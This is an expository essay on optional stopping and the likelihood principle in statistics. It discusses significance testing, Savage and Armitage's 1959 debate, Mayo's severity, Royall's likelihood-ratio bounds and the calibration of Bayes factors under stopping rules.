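The chance of at least one false rejection here is only 19%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests, because successive tests share most of their data. The correlation between z after m observations and z after a larger number n is √(m/n), which is 0.98 for 24 and 25 observations but only 0.1 for 1 and 100. Each hundredfold increase in the data therefore gives the researcher an almost independent test, and she can run as many of these as she likes.

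The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far z moves from zero as the number of observations, n, increases. With probability 1, z keeps returning to values close to ±√(2 ln ln n). That quantity grows without limit, so z eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed cutoff. It grows extremely slowly, from about 2.0 at a thousand observations to 2.3 at a million and 3.3 at 10¹⁰⁰.

Although the researcher is certain to succeed, the average number of observations she needs is infinite. If it were finite, then by a theorem of Abraham Wald's, the average of n·z² at the stopping point would equal the average of n. But she stops only when z² is at least 3.84, so the first average must be at least 3.84 times the second, which is a contradiction. The guarantee of eventual success therefore has little practical use, and the 14% for five tests is a more realistic danger.

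Coins give lower rates, because few p-values are possible and no two-sided test can reach the 5% level before the sixth toss. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces the 1969 figures for data of this kind: 5.5% after 10 tosses, 10.7% after 20 and 22.7% after 100. The record of 9 heads and 3 tails cannot have come from someone who was testing after every toss to show that the coin favours heads. The last toss was a tail, so she would have had 9 heads and 2 tails after 11 tosses, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033, and would have stopped by then.

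Optional stopping is common. *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* (Albers, 2019) collects anonymous surveys in which 37% of ecologists, 51% of evolutionary biologists and 56% of American psychologists admitted having done it at least once. Albers adds that it exaggerates effect sizes, because researchers stop when chance has pushed the averages apart. But extra looks at the data also increase the chance of detecting a real effect, so the error rate alone does not determine how many published findings will fail to replicate, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (2020) notes.

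A frequentist can look at the data repeatedly and still keep the overall error rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each look. Pocock gives thresholds of 0.029 for two looks, 0.016 for five and 0.011 for ten. He illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, supposing that its organizers planned five analyses. At the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, which gives a p-value of 0.039. That would have been significant if the organizers had planned a single analysis of the same 126 patients, but it is above the threshold for five looks, and Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive. Someone who accepts the LP must draw the same conclusion from these patients whether one analysis was planned or five.

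### Stopping rules that matter on every view

The dispute concerns only noninformative stopping rules. A rule is noninformative if, given the data so far, the probability of stopping is the same for every value of the parameter θ. The rule "stop when z reaches 1.96" qualifies, although it depends on the data. So do accidental interruptions, such as a power cut that is equally likely whatever θ is.

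When a stopping rule is informative, the decision to stop is itself evidence about θ. Suppose the coin's maker knows whether θ is 1/2 or 3/4, and halts the tossing after toss 12 with probability 0.8 if the coin is fair and 0.2 if it is biased. The twelve tosses alone favour θ = 3/4 by 4.8 to 1, but his decision to stop favours a fair coin by 4 to 1. Together they favour θ = 3/4 by only 1.2 to 1. Similarly, the organizers of a clinical trial might stop it because they have seen unpublished results from another trial of the same drug. Fletcher (2019), in *Stopping rules as experimental design*, notes that all parties agree that such rules matter. The LP implies that they do, because the likelihood function for everything observed now includes the decision to stop.

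Concealing data is a different problem from optional stopping. If a researcher tosses the coin in five separate sessions and reports only the best one, the reader does not have all the observations, and the LP does not justify treating that session as the whole experiment. Optional stopping is harder to judge because the researcher may report every observation she made.

### The exchange of 1959

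*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records a seminar in London in July 1959 where the two sides met. Savage opened with an example like the coin one, in which 6 flies in a sample of 100 had red eyes and the sample could have come from either of two sampling plans. He then supposed that the experimenter had stopped because he felt he had enough data to overthrow a theory that only about 1% of the flies have red eyes. In Savage's view, neither the choice of plan nor this reason for stopping changes the evidence.

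Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule but counted this against them. If a man deliberately stops when his data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He also asked whether Bayesians had the same problem as significance testers. With a uniform prior over all values of μ, a sample mean two standard errors from zero also puts zero in the tail of the posterior. A researcher who keeps sampling until the mean is that far from zero can therefore be sure of getting a posterior that counts against zero, even when μ is zero.

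Savage answered that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine, and gave an example. An urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to convince you that red is in the majority draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so he needs three more red draws than black. If black is in the majority, the chance that he ever gets there is (1/3)³, or 1/27. Savage considered the example typical, since a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses fixed in advance can seldom become large in favour of the false one.

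Savage's answer for normal data was less reassuring. Suppose you hold a spread-out prior for μ, and someone samples until your odds that μ is positive have increased tenfold. If μ is negative, the sampler succeeds with probability at most 1/10, averaged over the negative values of μ and weighted by your prior. Savage conceded that if μ is only very slightly negative, the sampler is almost sure to succeed. He did not think this objectionable, because you were confident from the start that μ was not so close to zero. A frequentist wants protection for every value of μ, including those the prior makes improbable, and Savage's guarantee does not provide it.

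Cox objected that the Bayesian analysis answers a different question. After many observations with an average very near zero, either μ is exactly zero or it lies in a narrow band around zero. A smooth prior gives that band very little probability, so choosing that prior partly settles the question before any data are collected. I. J. Good replied that one could choose a prior concentrated near zero. Savage added that the defects of one kind of prior do not justify a procedure that is incompatible with every prior.

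George Barnard proposed in 1947 that stopping rules are irrelevant. Savage recalled hearing the idea from him in 1952 and thinking it scandalous. By 1959 Savage found it obvious, while Barnard had come to think it held only when choosing among fully specified hypotheses. Barnard now thought the stopping rule mattered when asking whether data agree with a single hypothesis and no alternative has been specified. He said that if an investigator of extrasensory perception announces that he will continue until his subject's score is significant, one should look at how long it took him.

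The table above makes Barnard's suggestion exact. When the researcher who tests after every observation stops at observation n, her p-value is the chance that she would have stopped by then if μ were zero. It is 0.05 if she stops at the first observation, 0.19 at the tenth, 0.37 at the hundredth and 0.53 at the thousandth. These p-values are valid in the sense required of every method here. But they violate the LP, because a single planned test after 100 observations with the same average would give 0.05 instead of 0.37.

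### Does the example refute the likelihood principle?

Cox thought it should matter why data collection stopped. In 1977 he wrote that, when the question is whether data are consistent with a parameter value of zero, the example was "enough to refute the strong likelihood principle" (reported in Mayo 2013, *Who is allowed to cheat?*).

Savage's urn and Armitage's example give such different results because they use different alternatives. Suppose the researcher stops after 1,000 observations with z at 1.96, so that the average is 0.062. The best-supported value of μ is 0.062, and the data favour it over zero by a ratio of 6.8. She is sure to reach at least this ratio eventually, because the alternative is always the value that best fits the data so far. If she had fixed the alternative at μ = 0.2 before she began, continuing to sample would have worked against her, since the same 1,000 observations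 favour zero over 0.2 by about 2,000 to 1.

A defender of the LP can therefore accept Armitage's calculation and blame the comparison with the best-supported value. But people often want to know whether there is any effect at all, without specifying its size, and the likelihood function provides no single ratio for that question. A Bayesian can obtain one by averaging the likelihood over a prior, but then has to defend the prior against Cox's objection.

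Another defence is to require a larger z as n grows, which the LP permits because n affects the likelihood function. If the cutoff rises fast enough, the researcher has only a small chance of ever reaching it when μ is zero, and someone who tests only once is protected as well. But someone who planned 100 observations and never looked at them early must also meet the stricter cutoff, because under the LP her data support the same conclusion as they would if she had looked a hundred times. The example therefore refutes the LP only for someone who insists that a single planned test should keep the usual cutoff of 1.96, as Cox evidently did and most frequentists do.

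Birnbaum later changed his mind about the likelihood principle. In 1969, seven years after his proof, he objected that likelihoods do not permit "useful appraisal, and thereby possible control, of probabilities of erroneous interpretations," in a passage that Mayo quotes. He replaced them with a requirement he called the confidence concept. In the form published in 1977, the year after his death, a concept of statistical evidence is plausible only if, for any two rival hypotheses, it yields strong evidence for the second over the first with small probability when the first is true, and with much larger probability when the second is true.

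Savage's urn meets both conditions. A likelihood ratio above 10 for a red majority arises with probability 1/27 if that hypothesis is false, and with probability 1 if it is true and the sampler keeps drawing. In Armitage's example, a rule that declares strong evidence against μ = 0 whenever z reaches 1.96 fails the first condition, because it does so with probability 1 when μ is zero. Birnbaum's requirement is weaker than validity in one respect, because it concerns only reports of strong evidence and sets no exact limit for every score. But it makes the frequency of misleading reports part of what "evidence" means, which the LP does not allow once the data have been observed.

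### Severity

Mayo turns the same idea into a measure. On her account, data provide good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. The severity of the test is that probability, which in simple cases is 1 minus the p-value.

For the twelve tosses, the claim that θ exceeds 1/2 passes with severity 0.93 under the 12-toss plan and 0.97 under the plan to stop at the third tail. The stronger claim that θ exceeds 0.6 passes with severity of only 0.77 and 0.88, respectively. Both claims have higher severity under the plan to stop at the third tail, so leaving the number of observations open does not automatically lower severity on Mayo's measure.

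In Armitage's example it does penalize them. After 100 planned observations with z at 1.96, the claim that μ differs from zero has passed with severity 0.95. If the researcher had been testing all along and stopped at the hundredth observation, the severity is 0.63, the chance that she would still have been sampling if μ were zero. Mayo's 2013 essay describes the severity as "low if not minimal," which points to a harsher calculation. With no upper limit on the sampling, the test can end only in rejection, so one might say that no worse result was possible and put the severity at zero. The figure of 0.63 is more sensible, because it distinguishes a researcher who succeeds at once from one who succeeds after a thousand attempts. It also agrees with Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs*, according to which the p-value accumulates over the looks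 up to the point of stopping. (QRPs are questionable research practices.)

In that essay Mayo answers an objection by Berger and Wolpert. Suppose a researcher plans 100 observations and obtains a p-value of 0.02, but might have applied for a grant to continue if she had found nothing. Berger and Wolpert argue that a frequentist would then have to factor her chance of winning the grant into the p-value. Mayo calls this crazy, because a researcher who fairly met her planned target has done nothing wrong, even if she might have been tempted to continue after a different result.

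The accumulating calculation supports Mayo. It treats a later success as weaker evidence than an earlier one, so looks that the researcher never took do not affect it. The result is 0.02 with or without the grant. Mayo has reduced the role of hypothetical choices but not removed it, because the looks the researcher did take still matter, and so does what she would have done if they had turned out differently. If she checked the results after 50 observations, the p-value depends on whether she would have stopped there if the result had been significant.

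Mayo also tells of a conversation with Good, who liked to joke that a frequentist can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch when the results look favorable. She replied that frequentists require the researcher to report the repeated tests, whereas a Bayesian may ignore them, so perhaps the Bayesian is the one allowed to cheat. Good said he had never thought of it that way.

### Are the experimenter's intentions evidence?

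Barnard's original argument, as Savage retold it in 1959, was that the plan of a sequential experiment is whatever the experimenter intended, and that his intention is "locked up inside his head." Savage said he had never been comfortable with this argument, but he, Edwards and Lindman made a similar complaint about classical statistics in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963). They thought it entirely proper for researchers to collect data until they prove a point or run out of time, money or patience.

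The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach add a case that matches the coin example. Two scientists work together, and one privately intends to stop after 12 observations while the other intends to stop at the third failure. By chance, the third failure comes on the 12th observation, so both plans end at the same time. It seems absurd that the meaning of their data should depend on whose plan they would have followed if the two had conflicted.

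Fletcher replies that the case shows ambiguity rather than irrelevance. The scientists can report both p-values, 0.073 and 0.033, and let readers see what the two analyses have in common. He also denies that intentions are hidden in any troubling sense. Courts establish them every day, and a stopping rule is part of the experimental design, which scientists must describe anyway so that others can repeat the work. He is right about this, since researchers who test after every patient act differently from researchers who test once, and their records will usually show it. But when two plans lead to identical actions up to the stopping point, as with the coin, they differ only in what would have happened otherwise, and Howson and Urbach's example remains a good objection.

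Sprenger (2009) makes a more practical argument in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*. An experimenter plans 46 trials and obtains 29 successes, for a p-value of 0.052. She then claims that she had planned to stop at the 17th failure, which lowers the p-value to 0.036 and makes the paper publishable. She has falsified no data, and hardly anyone could prove that she lied. Sprenger concludes that a measure of evidence for public use should not depend on something so easy to misreport.

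Fletcher answers that replication exposes misleading designs as well as false data. He cites Joseph Weber, who announced around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves and lost his credibility in the field after other groups failed to reproduce the result. The case doesn't fully answer the objection, because Weber made his procedures available, and no replication could reveal whether someone had really intended to stop at the 17th failure. A better answer is that a fact can be relevant even if people can lie about it. Researchers can also misreport how they assigned patients to treatments, but nobody concludes that the assignment is irrelevant.

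Sprenger also argues that no one can state a complete stopping rule in advance, since funds may run out or equipment may fail. Fletcher replies that an approximation is enough. If an outside event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the experiment after each toss, an experiment planned for 12 tosses still finishes about 99% of the time, and leaving the possible interruption out of the model hardly changes the p-value. This reply works for rare accidents but is less convincing for a trial whose organizers meet every few months and decide informally whether to continue. In the survey that Pocock describes, 22 of the 38 cancer trials that answered the question had no stopping rule. A frequentist can analyse such a trial under several plausible rules, but the answers may differ widely. Fletcher grants that ignoring the rule makes analysis simpler but denies that this shows the rule is irrelevant.

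Sprenger's final argument uses decision theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 9 times in 12 tosses. A frequentist will accept the hypothesis that the coin is fair if she learns that the plan was to toss it 12 times, and reject it if she learns that the plan was to stop at the third tail. If the coin is fair, she would do better to accept under both plans, and if it favours heads, she would do better to reject under both. Either way, some fixed response is better than waiting to hear the plan, so Sprenger infers that preferring to wait is incoherent. But Fletcher points out that the same proof applies to someone who ignores the plan and decides by tossing another coin. It applies to any response that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects, so it does not establish anything specific about stopping rules.

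Fletcher claims to have rebutted five arguments for the stopping rule principle, but he does not claim that the principle is false. He leaves aside the argument that derives it from the likelihood principle, so his rebuttals do not affect Birnbaum's proof.

### Relevant to design but not to evidence

Several philosophers have proposed compromises. Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, defines the reliability of an experiment as how well a proposed procedure can be expected to distinguish between hypotheses. Researchers assess this before collecting data, and the stopping rule affects it even if they accept the LP. Backe argues that both Bayesians and frequentists should refuse to run some experiments with optional stopping. Sprenger similarly argues that stopping rules matter for planning, where they affect cost and the probability of error, but that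 once the data are in, only those data count.

The distinction between design and evidence is sound, and frequentists already use it. In Cox's example of two instruments, a scientist would rather not choose her instrument by coin toss. But if she gets the precise one, her reading is as good as one from a better plan. Backe and Sprenger likewise treat optional stopping as a bad plan that may still produce good data.

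The comparison fails in one respect. Once the scientist knows which instrument she used, she also knows the error rate of her reading. With optional stopping, knowing that the experiment ended at observation 100 does not let us treat it as a single test of 100 observations, because every experiment that ends there under this rule has a significant result.

An editor or a drug regulator sees many finished experiments and needs a policy for responding to them. If the policy is to believe every result with z above 1.96, researchers who stop optionally will mislead the regulator far more than 5% of the time when their treatments have no effect. Choosing a policy is a design decision, so by Backe's standard its reliability matters. The regulator can ask about the stopping rule or use a method that remains reliable without that information. A Bayesian will say that posterior probabilities are such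 a method, at least on average over the prior. Sprenger's distinction doesn't settle what the regulator should do, because the experiments are over but the regulator still has decisions to make.

Gandenberger separates the claim that two results are equal evidence from the claim that we must use methods that treat them alike. He wants a method to lead to conclusions that are true or nearly so. He sees no general reason to think that treating equal evidence alike achieves this, though a Bayesian method may do so when its prior is well founded. Without such a prior, a frequentist method at least offers a modest guarantee about its errors. On this view, a scientist can accept that 100 observations with z at 1.96 are the same evidence under both plans and still report 0.05 for the planned test and 0.37 for the researcher who kept looking. These numbers would describe how the procedures limit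 false claims, and scientists would have to stop reading a p-value as a measure of how strongly the data count against a hypothesis.

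## How often can a likelihood ratio mislead?

In Savage's urn, someone who planned to keep drawing until the likelihood ratio favoured a false hypothesis by more than 10 to 1 had only a 1/27 chance of succeeding. By a general theorem, if a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio in favour of a given rival has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k, whatever the stopping rule. Readers of likelihood ratios can therefore ignore the stopping rule, as the LP requires, and still have a limit on their chance of being misled, provided someone names the rival before seeing the data.

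### The bound and its proof

Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x under the true hypothesis and q(x) its probability under the rival. The likelihood ratio for the rival is q(x)/p(x). To find its expected value, multiply the ratio for each outcome by the true probability of that outcome and add up the results:

Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

The true probabilities cancel, and the rival's probabilities add up to 1. (If the rival allows outcomes that the true hypothesis rules out, the total is less than 1.) Markov's inequality then gives the bound. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 cannot reach k more than 1/k of the time, because those occasions alone would push the average above 1. Hence

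P[q(X)/p(X) ≥ k] ≤ 1/k.

Suppose the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is θ = 3/4. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each tail halves it, so after 12 tosses with h heads the ratio is 3ʰ/4096. Nine heads give 4.8 and ten give 14.4. The ratio therefore reaches 8 only with at least ten heads, which a fair coin produces 1.9% of the time, within the bound of 12.5%. Under the plan to stop at the third tail, the ratio reaches 8 only if that tail comes on toss 14 or later, which has probability 1.1%. The exact chance, like other error probabilities, depends on the plan, but the bound holds under both plans.

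In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville extended the bound to the whole run of data:

P[the ratio is k or more after some number of observations] ≤ 1/k.

Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, gives a short proof. Every record of observations that ends when the ratio first reaches k is at least k times as probable under the rival as under the true hypothesis. The ratio can reach k for the first time only once in a run of data, so no two of these records can occur in the same run, and their total probability under the rival is at most 1. Their total probability under the true hypothesis is therefore at most 1/k.

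With a fair coin and no limit on the number of tosses, the chance that the likelihood ratio for θ = 3/4 over θ = 1/2 will ever reach 8 is about 10%. That is five times the chance for a single look after 12 tosses, so a researcher can raise her chance of a misleading result by continuing, but not above 12.5%.

The bound also makes 1 divided by the likelihood ratio, capped at 1, a valid score. For someone who named θ = 3/4 in advance, the fair coin's score is 0.21 under both plans, so this method satisfies the LP, unlike the p-values of 0.073 and 0.033. But the method has less power than the ordinary 5% test. A score of 0.05 or less requires a ratio of at least 20, which takes at least 11 heads in 12 tosses. If θ is 3/4, this happens 16% of the time, while the ordinary test needs only 10 heads and rejects the fair coin 39% of the time.

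### Why repeated p-values behave differently

A researcher who tests after every observation is certain to get a p-value below 0.05 eventually, yet she may never get a likelihood ratio of 20. If she tests only once, 1/p and the likelihood ratio each have at most a 1/k chance of reaching k. Only the likelihood ratio keeps this bound if she continues. As Chugg and colleagues explain, it behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. When the coin is fair, the next toss is equally likely to multiply the ratio by 1.5 or by 0.5, so on average the ratio doesn't change. A gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. The reciprocal of a p-value is not the capital in any such game, and for continuous data its expected value is infinite.

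The normal example shows the difference in terms of z, the standardized mean. Suppose that μ is zero, the standard deviation is 1 and the rival is μ = 0.2. After n observations, the ratio for the rival reaches 8 only if

z ≥ ln 8/(0.2√n) + 0.1√n.

This cutoff is 10.5 for a single observation, 2.04 for a hundred, 3.5 for a thousand and 10.1 for ten thousand. A significance test uses a cutoff of only 1.96 at every sample size. In large samples the likelihood ratio's cutoff rises in proportion to √n, and the largest values of z grow far too slowly to reach it.

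### Royall's programme

The statistician Richard Royall made the bound part of a general account of evidence in his 1997 book *Statistical Evidence*. He separated how to interpret data as evidence from what to believe and what to do. Rohde, whose lecture notes follow Royall, illustrates this with a diagnostic test that is positive for 95% of people who have a disease and 2% of people who do not. A positive result favours the disease by 47.5 to 1. If fewer than about 2% of the people tested have the disease, someone with a positive result is still probably healthy. Whether to treat that person also depends on the harm of treating healthy people and of leaving sick people untreated. But on Royall's view, the result is evidence of disease regardless of what one should believe or do. By the bound, a healthy person has at most a 2.1% chance of getting evidence this misleading. The actual chance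 is 2%, so the bound can be nearly exact.

Royall measured the strength of evidence by the law of likelihood and proposed likelihood ratios of 8 and 32 as benchmarks. Two urns illustrate what these values mean, one containing only white balls and the other half white and half red. Each white ball drawn, with replacement, doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn. Three in a row give 8, which Rohde calls moderately strong evidence, and five give 32, which he calls strong. The coin's ratio of 4.8 is slightly stronger evidence than two white balls, which give 4. Evidence in this sense always depends on which rival hypothesis is used for comparison, which *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) describes as the drawback of using the likelihood ratio.

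Followers of Royall don't treat a test's error rate as a measure of evidence, and Rohde gives an example that shows why. Toss a coin 30 times to test θ = 1/4 against θ = 3/4. The most powerful test at the 5% level rejects θ = 1/4 if there are 12 or more heads. But exactly 12 heads favours θ = 1/4 by 729 to 1. This happens because the test is designed to allow false rejections up to the 5% limit, even though 30 tosses are enough to distinguish the hypotheses with far fewer errors. If a researcher instead requires a fixed likelihood ratio, misleading evidence for either hypothesis becomes rarer as the sample grows.

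For a single look at normal data, Royall calculated the exact chance of misleading evidence. If the rival mean is Δ standard deviations from the true one, the chance that n observations favour the rival by k or more is

Φ(−ln k/(Δ√n) − Δ√n/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Royall called this the bump function because, as the rival moves away from the truth, the chance rises and then falls. The data can hardly distinguish a very close rival from the truth, so the ratio stays near 1. A distant rival predicts data that the true hypothesis almost never produces. Even at the worst distance, the chance is only 2.1% for a ratio of 8 and 0.4% for a ratio of 32, compared with bounds of 12.5% and 3.1%.

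The margin is much smaller when researchers check the data after every observation. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Blume and Choi, 2017) gives e^(−0.583Δ)/k as the approximate chance of ever reaching a misleading likelihood ratio of k, for normal data with no limit on the number of looks. Here Δ is the distance to the rival hypothesis in standard deviations. When Δ is 0.2, the chance of ever reaching 8 is about 11%. Royall's reassuring figures therefore apply to an experiment with one planned analysis, and someone who does not know the stopping rule should rely on 1/k.

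Blume and Choi apply the method to a trial of a drug given after surgery for pancreatic cancer. One hypothesis is that the drug has no effect, and the other is that it reduces the rate of recurrence or death to 41.5% of the rate under standard treatment. The trial stops when the data favour either hypothesis by 20 to 1, which takes 32 events on average. If the drug has no effect, the chance of stopping in its favour is 3.7%. If the drug has the hypothesized effect, the trial reaches the right conclusion 96.3% of the time. The organizers can check the data after every event without changing the threshold.

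### Choosing the rival after seeing the data

If θ = 3/4 had been chosen as the rival before the twelve tosses, a fair coin would produce a ratio of 4.8 or more at most 21% of the time. But 3/4 was chosen because it was the observed proportion of heads. After ten heads the best-fitting rival would have been 5/6, and after three heads 1/4. The 4.8 is therefore a maximised likelihood ratio, and the proof of the bound does not apply to it. That proof requires the rival's probabilities to add up to 1. If every outcome has its own rival, each probability comes from a different distribution, and for 12 tosses they add up to about 5.0.

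With one unknown parameter and one look at the data, this makes little practical difference. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a maximised ratio of 8 or more only if it lands heads at least ten times or at most twice, which has a probability of 3.9%. Blume and Choi show that for a normal mean, when all the rivals lie on one side of the true value, the chance of a misleading maximised ratio is exactly the maximum of the bump function.

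Repeated looks make a misleading likelihood ratio more likely, because the researcher can choose a new rival hypothesis after every observation. Blume and Choi calculate upper limits on this probability for normal data when the researcher first looks after a certain fraction of the maximum sample and then looks after every observation. The table compares these limits with the bound for a single rival named in advance. The table's one-look figures are exact, and the others are upper limits.

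| Required ratio | Rival named in advance, unlimited looks | Best-fitting rival, one look | Best-fitting rival, looks from 10% of the sample onwards | Best-fitting rival, looks from 1% onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 2.1% | 11.7% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Blume and Choi find these figures reassuring, and they are right about trials with a fixed budget and a delayed first look. But the figures depend on when the looks began and when they had to end. With no limit on the sample size, the chance of a misleading ratio is 100% for every k, for the same reason that repeated significance tests always reach significance eventually. Anyone reading a maximised ratio therefore needs to know the stopping rule.

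Fitting more parameters makes a misleading ratio more likely, even if the data are examined only once. Suppose a researcher measures several independent normal quantities whose true means are all zero, and compares that hypothesis with the best-fitting value for each mean. With two means, the chance that the ratio in favor of the fitted values reaches k is exactly 1/k. With ten, the ratio reaches 8 in 94% of experiments and 32 in 73%. The extreme case is a hypothesis that predicts the complete data. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon' or 'determinist' hypothesis*, quotes Barnard's 1972 remark that there is always the rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did." For the twelve tosses, the likelihood ratio favors this hypothesis over a fair coin by 4096 to 1.

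Royall accepted such ratios. In his example, the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of diamonds, which favours a deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1. He held that this is strong evidence, and that people who still think the deck is normal do so because of their prior beliefs. Rohde does the calculation with a prior that divides the probability of a trick deck equally among 52 kinds, one for each card. Drawing the ace multiplies the odds of the matching trick deck against a normal deck by 52, which cancels its 1/52 share of the prior, so the probability that the deck is normal does not change.

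Mayo replies in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) that prior beliefs cannot do this. A researcher who finds no overall effect may search through subgroups until one looks impressive, and the hypothesis she settles on may be quite plausible. Its prior probability and likelihood ratio are the same as if she had named it before the study, so neither reflects the search. Mayo adds that the correction would depend on the beliefs of the researcher, who is the person most likely to favour her own theory.

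The mathematics supports Mayo on this point. When a subgroup is named in advance, the probability of a misleading ratio of 20 or more is at most 5%. That bound doesn't apply to a subgroup found by searching, even though the data and the likelihood function may be identical. Royall can consistently report a ratio of 20 in both cases, but he can't use the bound to show that a ratio found by searching would seldom mislead.

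### The example that changed Birnbaum's mind

The example that helped turn Birnbaum against the LP appeared in his 1969 paper. He cited that paper again the following year in a letter to *Nature*, reprinted as *Statistical Methods in Scientific Inference* (Birnbaum, 1970). In Cox and Hinkley's simplified version from 1974, the parameter θ is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the observation x is a whole number from 1 to 100. If θ is 0, all 100 values of x are equally probable. Otherwise, x always equals θ.

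Suppose θ is 0 and the observation is 17. The likelihood of θ = 17 is 1 and that of θ = 0 is 0.01, so the data favour 17 over the truth by 100 to 1. Any other observation would have favoured some other false value just as strongly. A method that treats a maximised ratio of 100 as strong evidence against θ = 0 will therefore always mislead when θ is 0.

This does not contradict the bound. Someone who names θ = 17 in advance gets a ratio of 100 with probability 1/100 and a ratio of zero otherwise, so the expected ratio is 1 and the bound holds with equality. But there are 100 rivals, and every observation matches one. Pratt (1977), in *"Decisions" as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's "Confidence Concept"*, accordingly notes that likelihood ratios meet Birnbaum's later requirement for simple hypotheses, which specify a single distribution, but not for composite ones, such as "θ is not 0".

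Walley replies that the example discredits the maximised ratio but not the LP. The LP requires the conclusion to depend only on the likelihood function, but it does not require representing a composite hypothesis by its best-fitting member. The simplest alternative is to average the likelihoods of its members. If each of the 100 rivals has a weight of 1/100, their average likelihood is 0.01, the same as for θ = 0, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the observation is no evidence either way. Walley's own methods, which are not ordinary Bayesian ones, also give no evidence against θ = 0.

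Averaging restores the bound for any weights that add up to 1, as long as the researcher fixes them in advance. A rival with weight w produces a Bayes factor of 100w when x matches it. That factor reaches k only if w is at least k/100, and at most 100/k rivals can have weights that large. If θ is 0, the chance that x matches one of them is at most 1/k. The same holds in general, because a weighted average of distributions is a single distribution that someone could have named as the rival. For the coin, 3/4 was not named beforehand, and averaging over all values of θ with equal weight reduces the ratio against fairness from 4.8 to 1.4.

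Walley's reply convincingly defends the LP, but it helps Royall less. The law of likelihood still implies that an observation of 17 is strong evidence for θ = 17 over θ = 0. Royall declined to assign any strength of evidence to composite hypotheses, so he cannot use the average to explain why the ratio of 100 should not impress us.

### Unknown quantities under the true hypothesis

Averaging over rivals protects a true hypothesis that specifies a single distribution. But a hypothesis often leaves something else unknown, called a nuisance parameter. In Birnbaum's original example of this kind, someone takes one reading of an unknown quantity μ with an instrument that is either exact or subject to errors of up to 99 units. Whatever the reading, the best-supported combination is an exact instrument with μ equal to the reading. Its likelihood is at least 100 times that of any combination with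 an inexact instrument, even though one reading can't show how much an instrument's readings vary.

Lew argues that Birnbaum mishandled μ, because the question concerned only the instrument. Averaging the likelihood evenly over μ gives the two instruments equal support, as common sense suggests. Lew also considers two equal readings, which favour the best combination of a value of μ and an exact instrument by at least 10,000 to 1. An inexact instrument would produce equal readings about once in 150 times, not less than once in 10,000 as Lew states, because the readings can agree at any value, not just at μ. Averaging over μ gives a ratio of 150, which agrees with the bound, while the maximised ratio of 10,000 greatly exaggerates the evidence.

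The even average works here for every value of μ because the errors have the same distribution wherever μ lies. In the cancer trial, Blume and Choi remove a different nuisance parameter, the recurrence rate under standard treatment, which may change over time. At each recurrence, they use only the probability that the affected patient would be one who received the drug, given which patients were still at risk. The unknown rate cancels out of that probability, and the 1/k bound applies to the resulting ratio. Many problems allow neither solution. Averaging over the nuisance parameter then keeps the chance of misleading evidence within 1/k only on average over the parameter's possible values, and the chance may exceed 1/k for some of them. E-values generalize the likelihood ratio and keep the expected value at or below 1 for every value of the nuisance parameter.

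## Are Bayesian conclusions reliable when the stopping rule is ignored?

A Bayesian who chooses her prior without regard to the stopping rule can ignore that rule and still be reliable on average, provided that the true values of θ occur about as often as her prior implies. Validity requires reliability for each value of θ separately, and she has no guarantee of that. If her prior gives the true value too little weight, an experimenter determined to mislead her may be certain to succeed.

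Her posterior satisfies the likelihood principle because constant factors in the likelihood function cancel, as the 220 and 55 did for the coin. With a uniform prior on the bias, the Bayes factor against fairness was therefore 1.43 under both plans. If she initially thought the coin was equally likely to be fair or to have an unknown bias, her posterior probability that it is fair is 1/(1 + 1.43), or 0.41, so the tosses give her only weak evidence against fairness.

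### Calibration over the prior

Half the coins in a box are exactly fair, and the rest have probabilities of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone tosses each coin 12 times. About 10.7% of the fair coins and 15.4% of the others give either 9 heads or 3 heads, the two results with a Bayes factor of 1.43. Of the coins with these results, 41% are fair, which matches the posterior probability. If the person instead tosses each coin until the third tail, 1.34% of the fair coins and 1.92% of the others finish on toss 12, and 41% of the coins that finish then are again fair.

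Statisticians call such a posterior calibrated. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof that calibration holds under any stopping rule based on the data. Every record with a Bayes factor of c is c times as probable under the alternative, averaged over its prior, as under the null hypothesis. The stopping rule determines which records can occur, but any collection of records with that Bayes factor is also c times as probable under the alternative.

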